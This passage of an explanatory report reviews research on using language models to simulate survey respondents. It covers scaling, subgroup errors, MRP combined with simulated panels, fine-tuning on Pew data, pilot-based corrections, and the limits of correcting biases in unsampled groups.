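Within each family, larger models generally did better. *SimBench* describes the relationship as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in size adds about the same number of points. In the published scores for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, however, the gains appear to slow. From 3 to 32 billion parameters, the score rose from −12.0 to 23.8, or about 10 points per doubling. From 32 to 72 billion, it rose to 27.6, or about 3 points per doubling. Three models are too few to establish the shape of a curve, but Ziems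 and colleagues also see diminishing returns among larger models in the results.

In *SimBench*, models' scores fell when the prompt named a specific group instead of the general population. The drop was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious people are, 5.0 for political groups, 3.2 for urban and rural residents and 1.2 for men and women. *SimBench* chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions. Better models also lost points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost more on average (3.1) than DeepSeek-V3 (1.3), which had a lower overall score.

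Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, studied such gaps directly. They trained 255 models with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and measured how the difference in performance between two sets of test data, such as two dialects of English, changes with scale. If each group's loss follows a power law with its own exponent, the ratio between the two losses does too:

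$$\frac{L_1}{L_2}=\frac{a_1}{a_2}\,C^{\,\beta_2-\beta_1}$$

Suppose one group's loss starts at 0.60 and falls with an exponent of 0.10, while the other's starts at 0.50 and falls with an exponent of 0.25. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the losses are 0.38 and 0.16. Both have fallen, but the first has gone from 1.2 to 2.4 times the second. A researcher who compared the two groups using simulated answers would then have a poor estimate for the first group and a fairly good one for the second, and could mistake the difference in quality for a difference in opinion.

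### More respondents, more compute, more writers

More data can mean several things, of which the cheapest is more simulated respondents. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated people's answers to four questions, including which German party they feel closest to. For that question, they gave each simulated person up to 100 facts from a real survey respondent's answers. The table gives the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions.

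| Simulated people | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 250 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The error fell little after the first 50 to 100 simulated people. When Wang and colleagues instead drew increasingly large samples from the real respondents, the error kept falling towards zero. Simulating more people therefore removes only the random variation that comes from simulating too few.

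The remaining error may not be an identification failure, because it depends on the model and the prompt. Qwen3 8B levelled off at about twice the error of the other two models. GPT-4.1's error was 0.67 when the prompt contained no facts about the person and 0.16 when it contained all of them.

More compute on the same text can reduce estimation error. It may also reduce elicitation failure, if larger models make better use of the traits in a prompt. A larger compute budget usually also means training on more of the corpus. At the rate that Ziems and colleagues found in DCLM, the names of Myanmar's ten cities appear about 7,600 times in 10 billion tokens and about 76,000 times in 100 billion. The additional mentions help a model learn what text that mentions these cities contains, but they come from the same kinds of authors.

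If selection causes an identification failure, only text from the people now missing from the data can reduce it. If the share of a group who write rises from a tenth to a half, Manski's range for the group's opinion narrows from 90 points to 50. The new text also has to be candid and contain something that links its authors to the group, such as a farmer's age and district in an interview transcript.

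The psychology experiments weakly suggest that data from the right people matters more than model size. In several of the tasks that improved least with scale, the researchers had recruited unusual participants, such as people with schizophrenia or amnesia, or had studied how individuals differ. Ziems and colleagues trained seven models further on records of human experiments and retested them on five of the tasks that had scaled weakly. On one, a study of how impatience relates to people's willingness to explore, the largest models then did significantly better than the smallest. On the other four they didn't, so missing data explains at most part of the weak scaling.

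### How scale could help indirectly

A defender of scale can argue that a model doesn't need a group's own writing if it can reason well from other people's. Suppose 70% of a district's writers support a policy but only 34% of all residents do. A model that imitates first-person passages will answer 70%. A more capable model might also have read that the district voted against a similar policy, that most of its online posts come from one university town, and that online support was much higher than the vote in similar districts. It could then infer that 70% is too high.

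This reply addresses the identification argument directly, because a reported vote, like a published survey, would make the text of the two populations differ. Most large groups leave similar evidence in election results, court records, sales figures and journalists' reports. A small model may be unable to combine such scattered evidence, so this ability could well grow with scale.

Some of the evidence fits this account. The controlled models became steadily better at simulating people in Myanmar, although the country appears rarely in their training text and few of its villagers are likely to have written any of it. In *SimBench*, models' scores correlated at 0.94 with their results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, but at only 0.48 with their results on competition mathematics. These correlations are based on only eight models and their 95% intervals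 overlap, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Ziems and colleagues found that how well models simulated people in Canada was most closely related to their results on tests of everyday common sense, and much less to their results on programming.

A larger model can predict survey answers from Myanmar more accurately without having learned anything more about Myanmar. People almost everywhere say that family is very important to them, and the larger model may simply be better at predicting how people in general answer surveys. Ziems and colleagues didn't compare the models with a baseline that ignores the group, so their curves can't separate knowledge of a group from knowledge of people in general.

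*SimBench* found mixed effects from giving models more time to think, although more time should help if better reasoning about groups is the main source of the gains. A higher reasoning setting raised o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0, but letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering lowered its score from 40.8 to 39.5, and asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score from 34.6 to 33.1. These were early reasoning models, and newer ones may benefit more from the extra time. But the audits of combined traits found that newer models, though more accurate, still drop traits, so they haven't yet learned to reason about narrow groups as the argument requires.

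Indirect inference also works best for well-documented groups, which need it least. A district has election results and news coverage, but nobody counts the votes of its rural widows over 65 separately, and few people write about them. A model would have to extrapolate from widows elsewhere. A larger model may choose better comparisons, but the text contains little evidence of when those comparisons fail.

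If the indirect account is right, then among groups whose members write equally little, simulations should improve faster with scale for those that other people describe often and in detail. The city counts measure only how much text mentions a country, so testing this would also require an estimate of how much of that text the country's own people wrote.

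## Trials that add human survey data

The amount of human data needed to correct a simulation gives some idea of what the model lacked. If answers from a few dozen people are enough to correct an error, it was probably a simple one, such as overstating support by the same amount in every group. If only a survey of the group itself corrects it, the model lacked information about that group that other groups' answers couldn't supply either.

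### A contest on Korean media use

Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared ten ways of estimating figures for small subgroups. Kim registered the design and the rules for judging the results before running the comparison, though an earlier pilot had informed the predictions. The data came from the Korea Media Panel Survey, an annual household survey with 8,675 usable respondents in 2024. Kim divided the respondents into 14 cells by sex and seven age bands, and treated the full survey's figures as the truth. Each method estimated these figures with the help of a random sample of 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 people. Kim drew 200 samples of each size.

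- Six methods used only the new sample: each cell's own average, that average reweighted to match known population totals, a simple regression on age and sex, MRP, a method that pulls every cell towards the overall average, and the overall average itself.
- Two used the previous year's survey, either unchanged or updated with the new sample.
- Two used simulated respondents, either corrected for bias or updated with the new sample.

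Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and LG's K-EXAONE each simulated a panel by answering as about 8,000 invented Koreans. The main comparison covered six yes-or-no questions about media use, such as whether a person uses YouTube.

When every cell could be sampled, MRP was the most accurate of the six methods that used only the new sample. Its average error with 100 respondents was 6.5 percentage points, which would take about 384 respondents to match using each cell's own average. Without correction, the simulated panels were off by 13.7 points (Gemini) and 14.4 points (EXAONE). Cell averages from 50 real people, fewer than four per cell, were slightly more accurate than these thousands of simulated answers, with an error of 13.0 points.

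Kim also removed each cell in turn and used the methods to estimate it from the other 13. The table shows the average error for the removed cells in percentage points. The second and third rows use the EXAONE panel.

| Method | 50 people | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average of the sample | 13.7 | 13.0 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 12.1 |
| Simulated panel, updated with the sample | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
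| Simulated panel, corrected for bias | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| MRP with the Gemini panel as an extra predictor | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Previous year's survey | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The previous year's survey was hard to beat because it had 9,699 respondents, including people from the missing cell. Simulation adds little when such a survey exists.

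### Why updating did nothing for an unseen cell

In the second row, the error stays at 14.4 points however many people Kim sampled. The method treats the panel's figure for a cell as a prior, a starting estimate that real answers then revise. Let p₀ be the panel's figure for the cell and κ the number of real respondents that the method treats it as being worth. If y of the n people sampled from the cell use a service, the revised estimate, or posterior mean, is

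$$\frac{y+p_0\,\kappa}{n+\kappa}$$

Suppose the panel's estimate of use is 60% and κ is 20. If 3 of 10 sampled people use the service, the estimate becomes (3 + 12)/(10 + 20), or 50%. In an unseen cell, y and n are both zero, so the formula reduces to p₀κ/κ = p₀ and the estimate stays at 60%, even if answers from other cells change κ.

MRP and the bias correction both use information from other cells. If women in their seventies are missing, MRP uses the answers of men in their seventies and of women of other ages. For the bias correction, Kim measured the simulated panel's error in the cells with real respondents, fitted a straight line to those errors by age, and used it to adjust the figure for the missing cell. With 800 respondents, this removed 45% of the EXAONE panel's error, and 50 respondents were enough for most of that reduction. The remaining 7.9 points didn't follow the age trend,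 and sampling more people from other cells barely reduced them.

A correction can also increase error, because the researcher has to estimate it from a small sample. When Kim applied the same kind of correction to the previous year's survey, the survey's error rose from 3.7 to 5.6 points with 100 respondents and fell below 3.7 only with 800. The old survey had so little bias that the noise in the correction outweighed the benefit.

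Kim had predicted that, when a cell was missing, simulated panels would beat both MRP and the method that pulls cells towards the overall average. The panels clearly won 10 of 40 comparisons, none of them against MRP, and clearly lost 22.

### The same panel inside MRP

After the contest, Kim tried adding the simulated figures to MRP as one more predictor:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p_j)=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{sex}_j+u_{\mathrm{age}(j)}+\gamma\,(s_j-\bar{s})$$

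Here p_j is the share of cell j who use a service, s_j is the log-odds of the panel's figure for that cell, and s̄ is the average of s_j over the cells. The coefficient γ sets how much weight the panel gets, and the model estimates it from the cells that have real respondents. If the panel's figures are useless in those cells, γ ends up near zero and the result is ordinary MRP. If the panel overstates everyone's media use but gets the differences between cells roughly right, the other terms correct for the overstatement and the differences still help the estimates.

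With 50 respondents, adding the Gemini panel reduced the error on unseen cells by 2.75 points, from 11.1 to 8.3. At each sample size up to 400, MRP with this panel was slightly more accurate than ordinary MRP with twice as many people. The EXAONE panel reduced the error by only 0.83 points with 50 respondents, although its uncorrected figures were almost as accurate as Gemini's. A panel's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it can improve estimates when combined with survey data.

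This is some of the best evidence that simulated answers can contain information about a cell that a small survey of other cells lacks. But Kim devised the method after seeing the contest's results, and a stronger version of MRP achieved some of the gain without a language model. That version, which shares information between neighbouring age bands and includes an interaction between sex and age, reduced the error with 50 respondents to 9.9 points. Ordinary MRP with the Gemini panel added still had an error 1.5 points lower.

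This comparison is also easier than estimating values in a narrow subgroup. Its questions concern media habits, which vary strongly with age, and its cells combine only two traits. When a cell was removed, the sample still included people of the same age and the other sex. Kim also chose which cells to remove, whereas in a real survey a cell may be empty because its members are unusual. Even so, the averages hide large errors. With small samples, MRP's worst estimate for an unseen cell was off by almost 50 points.

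MRP's 95% intervals were also too narrow. When all cells were available and all eight of Kim's questions were included, the intervals contained the true figure 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but did not remove the bias from the model's assumptions.

### Fine-tuning on thousands of survey questions

Researchers can also train the language model itself on survey results. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) describes SubPOP, a dataset that includes 3,229 Pew questions for training. For each question, it gives the distribution of answers in 22 groups, each defined by one trait, such as living in the South. The researchers trained four base models to predict these distributions by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted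 and actual answers.

They then tested the models on the roughly 500 questions in OpinionQA, from Pew surveys they had left out of training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey by a different organisation. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers for the smallest and largest models.

| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
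|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompt only | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompt only | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance by about a third or more in every case. The fine-tuned 7B model was more accurate than the 70B model without fine-tuning, so training on survey data improved accuracy more than a tenfold increase in parameters did. MRP can't make these predictions because it needs people's answers to the question it is estimating. The language model could relate a new question to old ones, which it presumably learned to do mostly from text.

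More survey data should help further, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced 72% to 78% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce the distance for one of the models, Mistral-7B, from 0.096 to 0.07, which is still more than twice the distance due to sampling noise.

Fine-tuning also improved the models' predictions for groups that the training prompts never named. For example, none of the prompts mentioned an age group, but fine-tuning closed about 45% of the gap between Llama-2-7B's error and sampling noise for age groups, compared with about 47% for the groups named in training.

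This could have happened without the model learning anything about age, if it had become better at predicting how Americans in general answer surveys. To check, Suh and colleagues compared each education group's real answers with the model's predictions for every other education group. Real people's answers differ more when their education levels are further apart. The fine-tuned model's predictions showed a similar pattern, although training had named only two of the six levels. Without fine-tuning, the same model's predictions didn't show this pattern. Fine-tuning had therefore taught the model to use labels it hadn't seen in training, at least for education.

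However, the training data already included answers from people in these groups, though not under those labels. People over 65, for example, took the surveys, and their answers counted toward the figures for women, Southerners and Republicans. Their views are therefore easier to predict than those of people whom no survey reached.

Suh and colleagues leave combinations of traits as an open question. Their training prompts named one trait at a time, so training never penalised a model for ignoring a second trait, the main fault found in audits of combined traits. A suitable test would be to train a model on some pairs of traits, withhold others, and check whether its predictions for the withheld pairs were more accurate than those made by adding the single-trait differences.

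### Seventy-four respondents, or one person's earlier answers

Few researchers have thousands of survey questions about the group they study, but many can afford a pilot survey. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people judged the accuracy of true and false claims about COVID-19. The researchers gave models the answers of 74 respondents and tried to reproduce the answers of the other 1,392, whom they described by demographics, attitudes and sources of information.

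For each person, they calculated how much more accurate she rated the true claims than the false ones. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of this score:

| Method | Distance |
|---|---|
| No pilot data, all claims in one prompt | 0.72 |
| No pilot data, one claim per prompt | 0.48 |
| Five pilot respondents as examples, all claims in one prompt | 0.23 |
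| Five pilot respondents as examples, one claim per prompt | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned on the pilot, answering in words | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned on the pilot, with a separate layer to choose the answer | 0.17 |

Because the last two rows use the same model, Qwen3-8B, and the same 74 people, the difference between them comes from how the model learned and gave its answers, not from a lack of data. Choi and colleagues ran each version only once, so another run might give a different gap.

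They also used the pilot to correct the averages from the four methods that relied on prompts. For each claim, the corrected average is

$$\hat\theta=\bar{y}_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,(\bar{m}_{\text{rest}}-\bar{m}_{\text{pilot}})$$

where ȳ is the real pilot average, the two m̄ terms are the model's averages for the remaining people and for the pilot, and λ is larger when the model predicted the pilot respondents' answers well. On a four-point scale, people gave the false claims an average of 2.04. The four methods' own averages ranged from 1.77 to 2.06, but after correction all four were 2.11 or 2.12. That near-agreement suggests that the corrected figures came mostly from the 74 real people and hardly from the models. The correction helped the least accurate method and made some of the accurate ones slightly worse.

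The best fine-tuned model reproduced the relationships between people's traits and their scores less well for some subgroups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Choi and colleagues measured 0.85 for everyone but 0.40 for conservatives (95% interval 0 to 0.65). If the pilot had the same share of conservatives as the rest of the survey, it included only about 11 of them. A pilot large enough to correct a simulation of the whole population may therefore be far too small to correct it for a subgroup.

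Another approach gives the model more information about each person instead of examples from other people. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models a person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions from a 2024 survey of Taiwanese voters, then had them predict that person's answers to 14 others. Despite the paper's title, all the questions came from the same survey. The prompt also included the distribution of answers in the population, so the models weren't relying on text alone.

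| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographic traits | 47.0% |
| Best language model (Qwen3.5 27B) | 52.1% |
| Random forest, with the same facts about each person | 58.3% |

The random forest, a standard statistical method, learned from about 960 other respondents who had answered the target questions. The language model had no such examples, but it achieved nearly half of the random forest's improvement over always choosing the most common answer. Demographic traits alone added almost nothing, as one would expect if people within every cell hold many different views.

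The language models averaged 67% accuracy on the question of which party would best improve welfare, and the random forest scored 66%. The gap was largest on the question of where Taiwan should stand between independence and unification with China, on a scale from 0 to 10. The language models averaged 23% and the random forest 56%, so other voters' answers contained a pattern that the language models didn't apply. Removing safety training, which might have made the models evasive on such a sensitive subject, raised one model's accuracy on this question from 12% to 18.5% but lowered another's from 28% to 19%.

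A model can use a pilot survey of a group's members to estimate how people outside the pilot would answer the same question. Giving the model each person's earlier answers instead helps it fill in questions that person wasn't asked. Ku and colleagues measured individual predictions, so their accuracy figures don't measure how closely the models matched any group's distribution.

### Simulations built from interviews

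Some researchers give the model even more of a person's own words. *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people* (2024), by Park and others, based each simulated person on a two-hour interview with a real American. The simulated people predicted the participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers.

Researchers calculate this figure by dividing the share of a person's answers that the simulation matches by the share that she repeats when asked again. If she repeats 80% of her answers and the simulation matches 68%, the score is 85%. This is fairer than expecting perfect accuracy, since nobody could predict answers that change from one interview to the next. But it can hide differences between groups. If members of another group repeat only 70% of their answers, a simulation that matches 59.5% also scores 85%, although it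 gets more answers wrong.

The interview supplies much of the information behind a high score here, so the score is not evidence that a group's values can be recovered from training text. A model given a two-hour interview with a widow who has never written anything online might predict her answers well, even if its training text contained nothing by or about women like her. The model would still need general knowledge, which text can supply, to infer what her remarks imply about a question she wasn't asked.

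Interviews also don't increase the number of people in a sample. If a researcher interviews 30 randomly chosen rural widows, the model may predict how those 30 would answer a hundred new questions. But even if every prediction were correct, the estimate for all rural widows would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 points on an evenly divided question, the same as if the researcher had asked the 30 women directly.

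### How many respondents a model is worth

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2026) estimates how large a survey a simulation can replace, based on the number of simulated answers a researcher can use before the result becomes misleadingly precise.

If 40% of people support a policy and a model simulates 60% support, the usual 95% confidence interval from 10 simulated answers will probably include 40%, but an interval from 1,000 answers almost never will.

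The method uses questions that real people have already answered. For each one, Huang and colleagues take the first k simulated answers and calculate an interval for the average,

$$\bar{y}_k\ \pm\ z\,s_k\sqrt{C/k}$$

where ȳ_k is the average of those answers, s_k their standard deviation, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The factor C widens the interval to allow for the model's bias. Let G(k) be the share of questions for which the interval misses the real respondents' average. The method then selects the largest usable number of simulated answers:

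$$\hat{k}=\max\{k:\ G(i)\le \alpha/2\ \text{ for every } i\le k\}$$

For 95% intervals, α is 0.05, so the interval can miss the human average on at most 2.5% of the questions. The limit is α/2 because the human average is also an estimate. When an interval misses the true figure, the human average is on the opposite side of the true figure from the interval about half the time, so the test is sure to catch only about half the misses. Dividing k̂ by C gives the number of people the model is equivalent to.

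In their experiments, Huang and colleagues set C to 2 and used a similar but more cautious interval. On 385 questions from OpinionQA, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. Every model was worth about 20 people or fewer at predicting whether school students would answer mathematics questions correctly. A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question.

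The number depends mostly on the questions where the model does worst, because the intervals have to work for nearly all questions. A model that is accurate on most questions but badly wrong on a tenth of them would get a low number. The figure of 58 is for the whole US population, and calculating one for rural widows would require real answers from rural widows to similar questions.

A simulation's value also depends on how much human data a researcher already has. In Kim's contest with all cells available, the corrected EXAONE panel combined with 50 respondents was as accurate as cell averages from about 175 people. Combined with 800 respondents, it was less accurate than cell averages from only 400, so adding the panel reduced accuracy.

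### Biases that other groups' answers can't reveal

Human data from some cells can correct a simulation's error in another cell only if the cells share that error. Write the simulated support in cell c as

$$\hat{p}_c=p_c+b+d_c$$

where p_c is the real support, b is a bias common to all cells, and d_c is a further bias peculiar to cell c. Real respondents in several cells make it possible to estimate b, but they say nothing about d_c in a cell that nobody sampled.

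For example, suppose a simulation overstates support by 10 points in three surveyed cells, and there are two possibilities for the fourth:

| Cell | Surveyed? | Simulated support | Real support, population A | Real support, population B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young urban | yes | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Older urban | yes | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| Older rural | yes | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Young rural | no | 60% | 50% | 75% |

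Subtracting 10 points from the simulated figure for young rural people gives 50%, which is correct in population A. In population B, the correction increases the error from 15 points to 25. This is an identification failure, because the model and the survey would give identical results in both populations if the two produced the same text. Surveying more people in the first three cells would make the estimate of the 10-point bias more precise but would not reduce the 25-point error.

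In Kim's contest, the collection of invented Koreans included nobody under 19, so the simulated teenagers were all 19. The survey's teenagers were aged 10 to 19, and only 15.5% were 19. The EXAONE panel's figures for teenagers differed by 7.5 points from those of real 19-year-olds and by 11.8 points from those of the whole teenage cell. When Kim removed the teenagers of one sex and sampled 100 people from the other cells, the corrected panel's error for the missing teenagers averaged 13.1 points, compared with 9.7 for MRP. Kim could measure these errors only because the full survey included people under 19.

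Researchers have to sample the cell itself to find a peculiar bias, and smaller biases require larger samples. In population B, a random sample of about 30 young rural people would detect the 25-point error about four times in five. Detecting a 10-point error as reliably would take about 200 people. These figures assume that everyone in the sample answers. If mostly supporters of the policy refused, the survey could show 50% support even in population B, and the correction would appear to have worked.
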